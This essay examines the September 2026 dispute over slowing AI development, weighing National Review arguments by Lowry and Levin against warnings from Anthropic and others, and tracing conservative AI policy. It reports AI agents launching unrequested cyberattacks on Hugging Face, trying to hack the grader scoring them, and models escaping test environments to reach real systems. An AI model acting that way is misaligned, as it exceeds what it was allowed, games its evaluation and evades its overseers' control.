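# The National Review case against panic over AI risk, and the argument for carrying on

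## What set off the argument over AI panic in September 2026?

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading artificial intelligence (AI) company, and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. President Trump called the warnings exaggerated. The magazine *National Review* and much of the conservative press answered that the alarm was overblown or self-interested and that the United States should carry on. The carry-on position is the view that AI development should continue without a pause or new general restraints, and that people should handle harms as they appear.

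William F. Buckley Jr. founded *National Review* in 1955 as a journal of opinion for a conservative movement that barely existed yet. He brought free-market economists, religious traditionalists and anti-communists into its pages, and that alliance later shaped the Republican Party of Barry Goldwater and Ronald Reagan. Buckley wrote in his founding statement that the magazine "stands athwart history, yelling Stop," so an argument against stopping is slightly unexpected there. Its editors devoted an issue to opposing Trump's nomination in early 2016, so loyalty to the president alone does not explain their agreement with him about AI. Rich Lowry, who became editor in 1997 and is now editor in chief, has written about the September warnings.

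### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The newest version of Anthropic's Claude is an example. Journalists often call the companies that build such models frontier labs. Superintelligence, which is further off, means an AI system that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. A single system that could outdo both the best research biologists and the best hackers would qualify.

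An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. Suppose a model writes the code and runs the experiments that produce a better model, which then does the same work faster. If each round shortens the next, the people checking the results have less time at every step. Engineers call this process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it was starting across the industry. That is a weaker claim than saying an explosion is under way, since the early rounds could speed up research for a while and then run into limits.

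An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A widely discussed example in September came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and the attacks had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance.

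In misuse, a model does what its user wants and the user does harm with it, as when a terrorist gets its help making a biological weapon. Misuse and loss of control call for different defenses. In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) tied misuse to the safeguards developers put around a model and how they test them. Keeping control of a model, he wrote, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

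An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be a disaster, but people would recover from it. The September warnings included both kinds of danger, and a reply that works against one may not apply to the other.

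### From a resignation to a call for slower development

People in the industry were already uneasy by the end of the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

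On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was quitting Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He also said some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

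Coxon called the AI companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call it fake, so his complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt," and he was leaving the industry altogether, so he had no product to promote.

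The most quoted number came the next day from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment science is research meant to keep a model's aims in line with what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc reported both statements. Hubinger offered the figure as a personal view, and there is no record of past extinctions by AI to check it against. The figure carries weight mostly because he leads safety research at Anthropic and said publicly that the company had not solved the problem he works on.

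Amodei published his essay on Saturday, September 12, and gave two reasons for it. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but the thought of equally misaligned agents with greater abilities alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

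He asked for three things. First, frontier companies should give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuing employee-level access so that they can verify safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, the United States and its allies should try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China.

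Amodei expected that last step to be hard and ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

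Amodei proposed a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, rather than a pause, which is a complete stop for a time. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He said the pause some people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. He also claimed that a coordinated slowdown would not make the companies lose their commercial advantage or the United States lose its lead. Replies from Washington soon focused on the American lead.

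### Agreement and opposition in the industry

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, agreed with Amodei the same day. Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, quoted Musk's full response, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but the direction was correct.

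They agreed less about who should control a slowdown. Altman said that progress would still be rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be," and that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for Congress. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release, and preferred to give competitors a week or two to examine it. Hassabis had earlier proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Huamani (2026) compared these positions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, along with that of Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

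Two comparably prominent executives refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta held that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faced "significant liability" if it failed. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the world's largest chipmaker, whose processors AI companies use to train their models. He made much the same argument to the press that week, saying that market forces were already at work and "we don't need any new laws." On September 15 he and Amodei spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can," a line that Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed from the *Guardian*.

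Later that week Huang went further and told CBS News that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treated this as a hardening of his view, because weeks earlier Huang had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks can be consistent, though, since Huang accepts a company slowing itself down but objects to slowing everyone by agreement or by law.

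### The reply from Washington

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, took a similar line on Sunday, September 13. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down. He admitted that he could not see what they saw in the lab, and said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it. But he said they should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous lawsuits. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported the exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explained that Sacks wanted this product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline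 the companies.

Trump was blunter when he spoke to reporters in Ireland that Sunday. He said that the dire warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" that he did not identify. The United States was leading China, he said, and "whoever wins AI, wins." He conceded in passing that "we can put guardrails," but by Monday he was saying that the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rebuff to AI safety rules in three days. The same day Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, a phrase that the Associated Press quoted in the headline of *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

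House Speaker Mike Johnson made the China argument more fully. He opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed into emergency regulation. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. His objection to a moratorium applies much more to the bill Senator Bernie Sanders had promised days earlier, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, than to Amodei's essay.

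### Four claims behind the word "panic"

To call all this a panic can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

One is that the danger is unreal. Trump came close to saying this when he accused his opponents of "bringing up things that won't happen" (AFP, *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'*, 2026). Huang's estimate of zero runs only to 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so both men could technically be right. Anyone who dismisses the danger altogether needs to explain why AI systems could not do such harm, or why people would always be able to stop them.

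Trump made both charges in the same remarks, but they are in tension, because someone who calls the danger exaggerated concedes that there is some. Suppose the true chance of extinction within a decade is 1% and Hubinger has overstated it tenfold. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance still means an expected 80 million deaths. The exaggeration would matter a great deal for how much to spend on prevention, but it would not by itself justify doing nothing new.

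Sacks made a mild version of the charge that the people giving the warning are insincere, and other skeptics have long suspected that talk of doom is a way to make a product seem all-powerful. Motive matters much more where the public has to take an insider's word, as it does with Hubinger's percentage, than where outsiders can investigate for themselves. People who distrust the companies do not necessarily support carrying on. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, but he also called the existing race a recipe for the worst outcomes. His objection was to letting the industry regulate itself.

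Finally, a critic can hold that the proposed remedy is worse than the danger. Johnson's argument about China is of this kind. Whether the claim is true depends on the remedy, since a moratorium, a system of government approvals and a few evaluators with office access would not be equally burdensome. The carry-on position depends most on this claim. Its defenders could grant that the danger is real and the warnings sincere, and still win the argument if restraint would do more harm than it prevented.

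## What does National Review argue?

In *Will AI destroy humanity?*, Rich Lowry (2026) argued that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, and that trying to stop it would be a mistake even if the danger were real. The column came out on September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. It is syndicated, and The Patriot Post reprinted it as *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026). Because it is a signed column and not an unsigned editorial, it is better evidence of what Lowry, the editor in chief, thinks than of what *National Review* as a whole thinks.

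Lowry was answering Coxon and Evan Hubinger. He does not name Hubinger but repeats his estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He does not mention Dario Amodei's essay, which had appeared two days earlier, or the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He argues against the prediction of doom and the idea of stopping AI, but says much less that applies to Amodei's proposal, a slowdown with outside evaluators inside the companies.

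### Lowry's argument in steps

Lowry did not number his premises, but the column breaks up fairly easily. The hedges here ("unlikely," "hard to see," "presumably") are his.

1. People are unlikely to be foolish enough to give an AI system custody of nuclear weapons.
2. ChatGPT makes simple mistakes, so it surely could not carry out the complex tasks that an apocalypse would require.
3. A hostile superintelligence would have to do something in the physical world to kill everyone, and it is hard to see how it would.
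4. If an AI system has no physical agency, people could presumably unplug or contain it.
5. A malicious person who uses AI to make a killer virus is a different problem from AI that turns on people of its own accord. Years from now, when AI is much more advanced, society will need safeguards against such misuse.
6. The United States could not trust China to keep an agreement to slow research, and China might use one to get ahead by cheating.
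7. Protecting people against malicious uses of AI will itself require AI. If the United States slows or ends its research, it may be vulnerable to a superintelligence that its enemies build.

Conclusion: Americans should not let fear talk them into giving up a transformative technology.

The remarks about nuclear weapons, ChatGPT's mistakes, the missing mechanism and the off switch support the claim that the danger isn't real. The remarks about China and defensive AI support only the claim that stopping is unwise. The remarks about misuse fall somewhere between, because Lowry uses them to narrow the danger and so admits that part of it is real.

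### The claim that the danger is unreal

Lowry predicts that people will be prudent with nuclear weapons. In the *Terminator* films, an AI called Skynet receives control of the American arsenal and turns it on humanity, and he thinks that people who have seen how this ends will not repeat the mistake. He may well be right. But an AI system would not need to be given a weapon if it could break into the controls. Later in the column, while discussing criminals and terrorists, Lowry lists "nukes" among the dangerous systems that will need protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. If a terrorist could use AI to exploit a flaw in the controls, a rogue AI system could exploit it too.

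Lowry's 2026 line about Skynet relies on a film, which is a little odd given his earlier column. *In Defense of Killer Robots* (Lowry, 2022) made fun of critics who cited science-fiction movies after San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill people in extreme circumstances. The key word in science fiction, he wrote, is "fiction." The column shows that his impatience with AI fears predates the September warnings. The Skynet line is partly a joke, but if a film frightens people into refusing to give AI nuclear weapons, their fear is useful.

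The point about ChatGPT is the weakest in the column, and Lowry concedes most of it. He calls the product a "souped-up version of Google" that can get basic math or the New York Yankees roster wrong. He then acknowledges that the companies have much more powerful frontier models in their labs, which are reportedly improving faster than expected. Even without that concession, little would follow from the mistakes. A system can be unreliable about baseball and still be very good at finding flaws in software, which is the ability that matters for a cyberattack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also made the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

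Lowry's argument is stronger when he asks how AI would kill everyone. People who warn of extinction sometimes go straight from "smarter than us" to "everyone dies," and it is reasonable to want the steps in between. He suggests that a rogue AI might launch nuclear weapons, manufacture killer robots or release a deadly virus. To show that the danger is unreal, he would have to rule out all three, along with any he has not thought of. He gives a reason for doubting the nuclear scenario, says nothing more about robots and discusses the virus only as something a malicious person might make.

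Suppose each of the three routes is 97% certain to be closed, independently of the others. The chance that all three are closed is then 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, which leaves roughly a 9% chance that at least one is open. An open route would lead to catastrophe only if a system had both the ability and the inclination to use it, and people failed to stop it. Still, anyone who calls the whole scenario implausible because no mechanism is available has to be extremely sure that each route is closed.

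The virus is the hardest of the three to rule out on Lowry's own terms. He describes a person who uses an advanced AI system to design a killer virus and plan its release without detection, and he does not deny that AI might one day make this possible. A rogue system with the same knowledge would need only people to do the physical work, and it might pay them or deceive them about the purpose. Lowry quotes Coxon's warning that systems could "acquire real power and resources," but does not respond to that part of the quotation. Money and influence over people are at least the beginning of a mechanism.

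Lowry concludes too quickly that AI would be easy to switch off because it has no body. This is plausible for a model that runs only in its developer's data centers, but much less so for software that has spread to other people's computers, such as the botnet that Amodei feared. Someone also has to notice the trouble in time and be willing to shut down a service on which businesses may depend. Lowry mentions as film trivia that Skynet decided to attack after humans tried to deactivate it, but this is also an example of people trying to switch off a system too late.

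Lowry has given reasons to lower the probability of some scenarios, and people who give the warnings ought to meet the demand for a mechanism. But he has not shown that the probability is negligible, and he does not offer his own estimate to compare with Hubinger's.

### Misuse, and the safeguards Lowry would accept

Lowry is right to separate misuse from an AI system that turns on people, since the two call for different defenses. But the distinction does not make either danger smaller. A terrorist who used AI to kill most of humanity would do as much harm as an AI system that did so on its own.

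Lowry's answer to misuse is to put safeguards around dangerous systems such as nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. He says they will be needed in "a world years from now." Much of his argument depends on that timing, which he does not defend. Coxon spoke of a threat to human life by the end of the decade, and Amodei of serious trouble within a year. If either is close to right, then by Lowry's own reasoning the safeguards are needed now.

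He does not say what the safeguards against misuse should be or who should enforce them. Better security for laboratories and nuclear command systems would not restrict AI companies, so someone can support it and still argue for carrying on. Testing a new model before release to see whether it would help someone build a biological weapon is also a safeguard against misuse. But it would put a duty on the developer, and it comes close to the kind of outside check that Amodei wanted.

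Lowry also finds it easy to imagine AI-assisted breaches of financial systems and attacks on critical infrastructure, but he argues that these would not endanger all of mankind. That is a fair answer to Hubinger. It does not answer someone who would accept slower AI development to avoid a banking crisis or a long blackout.

### The claim that stopping is unwise

Lowry also argues that it is unclear how anyone could stop the development of AI, "even if one takes an alarmist view of the risks." He thinks a deal with China would be worthless because China could break it secretly and pull ahead. The world would then get Skynet anyway, he writes, "only with Chinese characteristics."

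That joke combines two fears. The first is that a Chinese lab would lose control of its AI. This is frightening only if rogue AI is a real danger, which Lowry has spent half the column doubting. If Americans could simply unplug such a system, presumably the Chinese could too. The second fear is that China would keep control of its AI and use it against the United States. This makes for a better argument because it requires only that AI be a powerful tool, which fits with everything else he believes, although it has nothing to do with Skynet. In either case, Lowry assumes that an agreement has to rest on trust and does not consider whether inspectors could check that both sides were keeping it.

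The argument about defense is a strong reason not to abandon AI research. An attack by an AI system may be too fast for human staff to handle, so a bank or a power company would want AI to help defend it. The argument is a weaker reason not to slow the research, because defenders need to keep pace with attackers, and a slowdown that held both back equally would leave the balance between them about the same. Defenders also have to be able to rely on the AI that protects them, and if misalignment is a real problem, that AI may be misaligned too.

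Lowry mentions AI's "other positive potential" in half a sentence and gives no examples. This is a surprising omission in a column that ends by defending a transformative technology, because how much risk is worth taking depends on how large the benefits are. Someone who expected AI to cure common cancers within a few years would have a much stronger case against delay than Lowry does.

The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Forswearing a technology means renouncing it, and hardly any of the people who gave warnings in September asked for that. The bill Senator Sanders had promised comes closest. Amodei could agree with Lowry's final sentence and keep asking for a slowdown. Lowry mentions a decision to "slow or end research," but he treats the two as if they had the same effect. A one-year delay and a permanent stop would differ enormously in how much they gave up and how far they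 let a rival catch up.

### What remains if the danger is real

Even if researchers described a convincing way for an AI system to kill everyone, and the off switch turned out to be unreliable, Lowry's points about China and defensive AI would still count, because he addresses them to readers who take the alarmist view. They would be reasons for the United States not to stop alone and not to sign a treaty that nobody could verify. But they wouldn't justify keeping outside evaluators out of the companies or leaving laboratories badly guarded, since outside evaluation and better security need not affect the American lead.

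The calculation would change, however. Any drawback to restraint is enough to rule it out if the danger is treated as zero, but Lowry would now have to weigh the risk from moving fast against the risk from falling behind. Suppose full speed carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and slowing down cuts this to 3% but adds a 1% chance that a hostile power gets superintelligence first and does equally terrible harm with it. Slowing down is then safer, at about 4% against 5%. If the added risk from the hostile power is 3%, the total rises to about 6% and slowing down is more dangerous. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. But Lowry cannot settle the matter by appealing to distrust of China without some estimate of the danger at home, and his main reason for treating that danger as small is the part of his argument that has failed in this example.

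### Levin's "tradition machine"

Yuval Levin had already defended a calm approach to AI in the magazine, on quite different grounds. Levin is a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, and edits the policy journal *National Affairs*. His post on the magazine's website, "How to Worry about Artificial Intelligence," accompanied his short *Wall Street Journal* article on regulating AI. The post was online by November 2025, so it is not a reply to Coxon or Amodei. Its examples are chatbots rather than agents.

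Levin begins with people who ask whether his modest approach is adequate to a technology that might kill everyone. He sees a good deal of "delirious catastrophism" in the debate. He attributes some of it to salesmanship and some to a wish for regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, in this case to hold back future competitors. Unlike Sacks or Trump, he also offers a sympathetic explanation. Engineers expect software to behave predictably, but an AI model may answer the same prompt differently each time and take analytical steps that nobody expected. Levin thinks this was bound to frighten them. He argues that policymakers deal with frightening uncertainty all the time and may sometimes be better judges of what to worry about and how much.

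This argument has some merit, since engineers have no special training in weighing risks and benefits for a whole society. But explaining why engineers are afraid does not show that they are wrong. They may have good reason to fear software that does things they did not expect, and officials who want to know what the systems can do still have to ask the people who build and test them.

Levin's main argument is about what kind of thing AI is. He asks readers to look at it from a "middle distance," between the technical details and general principles, where he sees an analytical technology that learns complex patterns from data and uses them to predict what should come next. With modest computing power it can guess the next word of a text message, and with vast amounts of data and computing power it can produce clear prose, images or sound. He thinks much expert judgment is a similar knack,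 which people acquire through long exposure to the patterns of their field, so he does not mean the description to belittle AI.

He argues that this kind of technology innovates by extending existing patterns, so in the arts, the social sciences and most of everyday life it may be "more of a tradition machine than a breakthrough engine." This could be useful. When photography took over some of the routine work of making pictures, painters responded by becoming more radical, and AI might likewise free people to look for new directions.

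It also leads him to conformity, a danger he takes more seriously than doomsday. When people ask ChatGPT about politics or culture, he writes, it gives them the received opinions of an elite, because its training data came from that elite's culture. He explains its invented sources in the same way, saying that it fills a gap in the record with something that fits, much as a dishonest high-school debater makes up the perfect quotation from George Washington. If AI in effect averages the internet under its programmers' guidance, and people use it for everything, the culture will become more like what it already is. Levin calls it a technology that may suit "an age of decadence." Even an AI that stayed fully under human control could do this damage.

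Levin also draws a lesson from the early internet. When he was a graduate student around 2000, political scientists were predicting that the web would bring "microdemocracy" and more accountable government. It did not, perhaps mostly because people did not want those things. The internet made society reflect people's desires more closely, for good and ill, and he suspects that AI will do the same. The example is a useful warning against confident forecasts, including reassuring ones. But applying it to AI means assuming that AI will keep serving what people want, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did something that nobody wanted.

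Levin makes one exception, for the natural sciences, where people cannot fully grasp the underlying patterns. There he thinks AI could produce "truly radical breakthroughs," and his first example is biochemistry. This causes trouble for the rest of his argument, because biochemistry is also one of the sciences needed to engineer a virus. Even an AI system that only extends existing patterns could be dangerous if that is enough to find a new pathogen or a new way into a computer network. His description is also a better fit for a chatbot writing a paragraph than for an agent that works toward a goal over many steps, trying one method after another.

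Levin grants that AI might quickly get out of human control and become a menace to the world, but he doubts that aggressive regulation or a specialized agency in the European Union would then be of much use. This is true once control is lost, but supporters of such rules want them in order to prevent that loss, and Levin gives no reason to think the rules would fail to do so.

He instead wants regulation to go through existing American government institutions, at least at first, with officials adapting familiar ideas about risk and benefit as they learn. The regulators who approve medical devices, for instance, could judge an AI program that reads X-rays. It is less obvious which regulator should judge whether a frontier model might escape its developer's control, because that risk is not specific to any one industry.

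Levin closes by telling readers to "calm down, strap in" and make the most of the technology while watching for ways it might magnify their vices. He expects "messy mistakes" and is confident that "we can handle it." His case for carrying on is more complete than Lowry's because he describes a way to govern AI as well as a reason not to panic. He does not mention China, so a reliable agreement with Beijing would hardly affect his case, though it would remove one of Lowry's main objections to a slowdown. A change in the technology could undermine Levin's case, as could a mistake too large to recover from. People usually learn to handle a new machine by making mistakes and correcting them, but he does not explain why every mistake with AI will be correctable.

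### Other voices at the magazine

Noah Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, wrote about the people who want to freeze AI development, and criticized them for taking the antinuclear movement of the late 1970s and 1980s as their model. ("Doomer" is a critics' label for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely.)

The magazine's podcast, *The Editors*, took a more optimistic view in February 2026. According to National Review's *AI Optimism?* (2026), a written summary of the episode, a panelist named Michael noted that some of the "doomerism" was coming from inside the industry. People had resigned from safety departments, and one talked of retreating to Britain to study poetry while there was still time. Michael was still surprised at how warmly he felt about AI. He doubted that it would destroy jobs, and gave the example of lawyers, who would still have to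 read the documents that a computer produced. That example is reassuring only if clients keep insisting on a human reader.

Hacking and accidents worried Lowry more. He listed the Equifax and Yahoo data breaches, the Stuxnet worm and the Colonial Pipeline attack, and thought the chances of something similar on a far larger scale seemed high, at least in the early days. Stuxnet is an awkward example for his argument about bodies, because it was software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by interfering with the equipment that controlled them. People wrote and aimed it, so it was not a rogue AI, but it did physical harm with no physical agency beyond the machines it infected.

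Michael also compared careless use of AI to setting powerful industrial machines "into random motion in your neighborhood." He expected this to cause major accidents but not an apocalypse, and he still thought it was time to be bullish. In his column, Lowry considers an AI system that turns against humanity and a malicious person who uses AI against other people, but he leaves out accidents like these, which may involve no malice at all. The Hugging Face incident, as Amodei described it, is closer to a runaway machine than to Skynet.

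Andrew C. McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor who writes on law and national security, addressed a different worry, the government's own use of AI. In *Mis-Anthropic*, a piece in the print magazine, McCarthy (2026) examined the Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic over how national security agencies could use Claude. The company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. McCarthy treated the dispute as part of the constitutional problem of balancing national security against individual liberty. The dispute also bears on the first step of Lowry's argument. Lowry may be right that nobody will give AI custody of the nuclear arsenal, but the government and one of its suppliers already disagreed about whether to let AI control lesser weapons.

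## How did the case against restraint become conservative policy, and who on the right rejects it?

Free-market think tanks were arguing for leaving AI developers alone well before Lowry did in his column. That position became federal policy in January 2025. By December 2026 the Trump administration still opposed new regulation in principle, but it was asking to examine frontier models before release and had given their developers a deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Some conservative writers and officeholders thought these measures were too weak.

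### What the think tanks would do instead

The most direct link between the think tanks and Congress is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is known for his writing on technopanics (public fears of a new technology that exceed the evidence of harm). In 2024 he proposed a moratorium on new AI rules, which he called a "learning period." A year later House Republicans voted for a ten-year version that applied to the states. Dean Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, before he joined the White House and helped write the administration's AI plan. Technology companies were lobbying for many of the same policies, so it is hard to say how much credit the think tanks deserve.

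Scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute worry about what the government might do with AI as well as what companies might do. In 2023 Cato's Jennifer Huddleston, who studies technology policy, proposed four principles for light-touch AI policy: see what existing law already covers, override conflicting state rules, prefer education to regulation, and limit the government's own use of AI. Existing laws against fraud and discrimination, for instance, apply whether or not the offender used an algorithm.

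Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Future*, an article that Cato republished, that existing law is not enough. He thinks companies revise their AI tools too quickly for ordinary regulation to keep up. He wants carefully evaluated pilot programs, rules that expire unless legislators renew them, and agencies that measure results. A state medical board might let clinics use AI to write up patients' notes for two years, compare the error rates, and let the permission lapse if the notes got worse. This is a sensible way to handle AI in schools and courts, which are among Frazier's examples, but like Levin's approach, it works only for mistakes that people can correct.

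The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation generally, has concentrated on jobs. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026) takes its main lesson from the American car industry. German and Japanese carmakers automated faster than American ones, and foreign companies' share of the American market rose from 21.2% in 1979 to 26.1% in 1980. Employment in the American industry fell from about 1 million in 1979 to 770,000 in 1982, then recovered to about 1 million by 1998, after American carmakers had automated too. Higgins concludes that a country that holds back AI to protect jobs may lose its lead across the whole economy. This is a reasonable warning about rules meant to save jobs, but it has little bearing on rules meant to stop an AI agent from attacking other people's computers.

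The Manhattan Institute has published two arguments against restraint that rest on nearly opposite views of AI. Riley, in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*, argues that AI has not lived up to the hype and therefore does not justify "draconian regulations." He cites a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would profitably automate about 5% of tasks and add roughly 1% to the global economy over ten years. The institute's magazine, City Journal, had opposed a pause in 2023. Its contributor thought that AI might soon outdo the best mathematicians and scientists, and that the main safety question was whether America or its rivals would reach that point first.

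The race hardly matters if Riley is right, but if *City Journal* is right, the technology is powerful enough to deserve some of the alarm. *City Journal*'s picture has held up better, since AI now outpaces people in many areas of research. According to the same article, societies have usually settled questions like these over decades of legislation and lawsuits, but with AI "we don't have decades." That challenges Frazier's expectation of a long period of patient adjustment, as well as the view that the matter should be left to the courts.

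David Sacks wanted the courts to discipline the companies through product liability. Liability needs no new agency, and it gives a company a good reason to avoid ordinary harms such as a hacked bank. It works less well for very large harms, because nobody could sue after an extinction and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an AI system did $2 trillion of damage and its developer had assets of $500 billion, the developer would bear at most a quarter of the cost, so it would have too little reason to spend money on prevention.

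### From the repeal to the fight over state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The order gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

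Vice President JD Vance delivered this message at a summit of governments in Paris that February. He told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also accused big companies that asked for safety rules of regulatory capture. The United States did not sign the summit's closing declaration.

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It told agencies to look for rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related money. Other chapters covered building data centers and power plants and selling American AI abroad. Although the plan favored speed, it also called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for the government to test frontier models for dangers to national security,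 including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Congress was less willing to limit the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but Congress had no federal AI rules to replace the suspended ones. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

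The senators agreed less than the vote count suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted with the majority once he had lost. Democrats who wanted AI regulation joined Republicans who wanted their states to keep the power to regulate, and a Republican could oppose the moratorium on federalism grounds without worrying about AI.

Trump tried a different approach on December 11, 2025, with an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules except those on child safety. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, so the states' laws remained in force unless courts struck them down or legislatures changed them.

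### Voluntary checks in 2026

The administration had already begun to change its practice by the time Jacob Coxon resigned. On taking office, it had repealed a requirement to report safety tests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the order as a sharp break from earlier policy.

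Trump's reaction to the September warnings sounded like a return to the older position. But on September 29 he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. The new term covers both ordinary chatbots and what researchers call superintelligence, so it may make the public argument harder to follow.

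The White House also announced an agreement with six AI companies that week. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance praised it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

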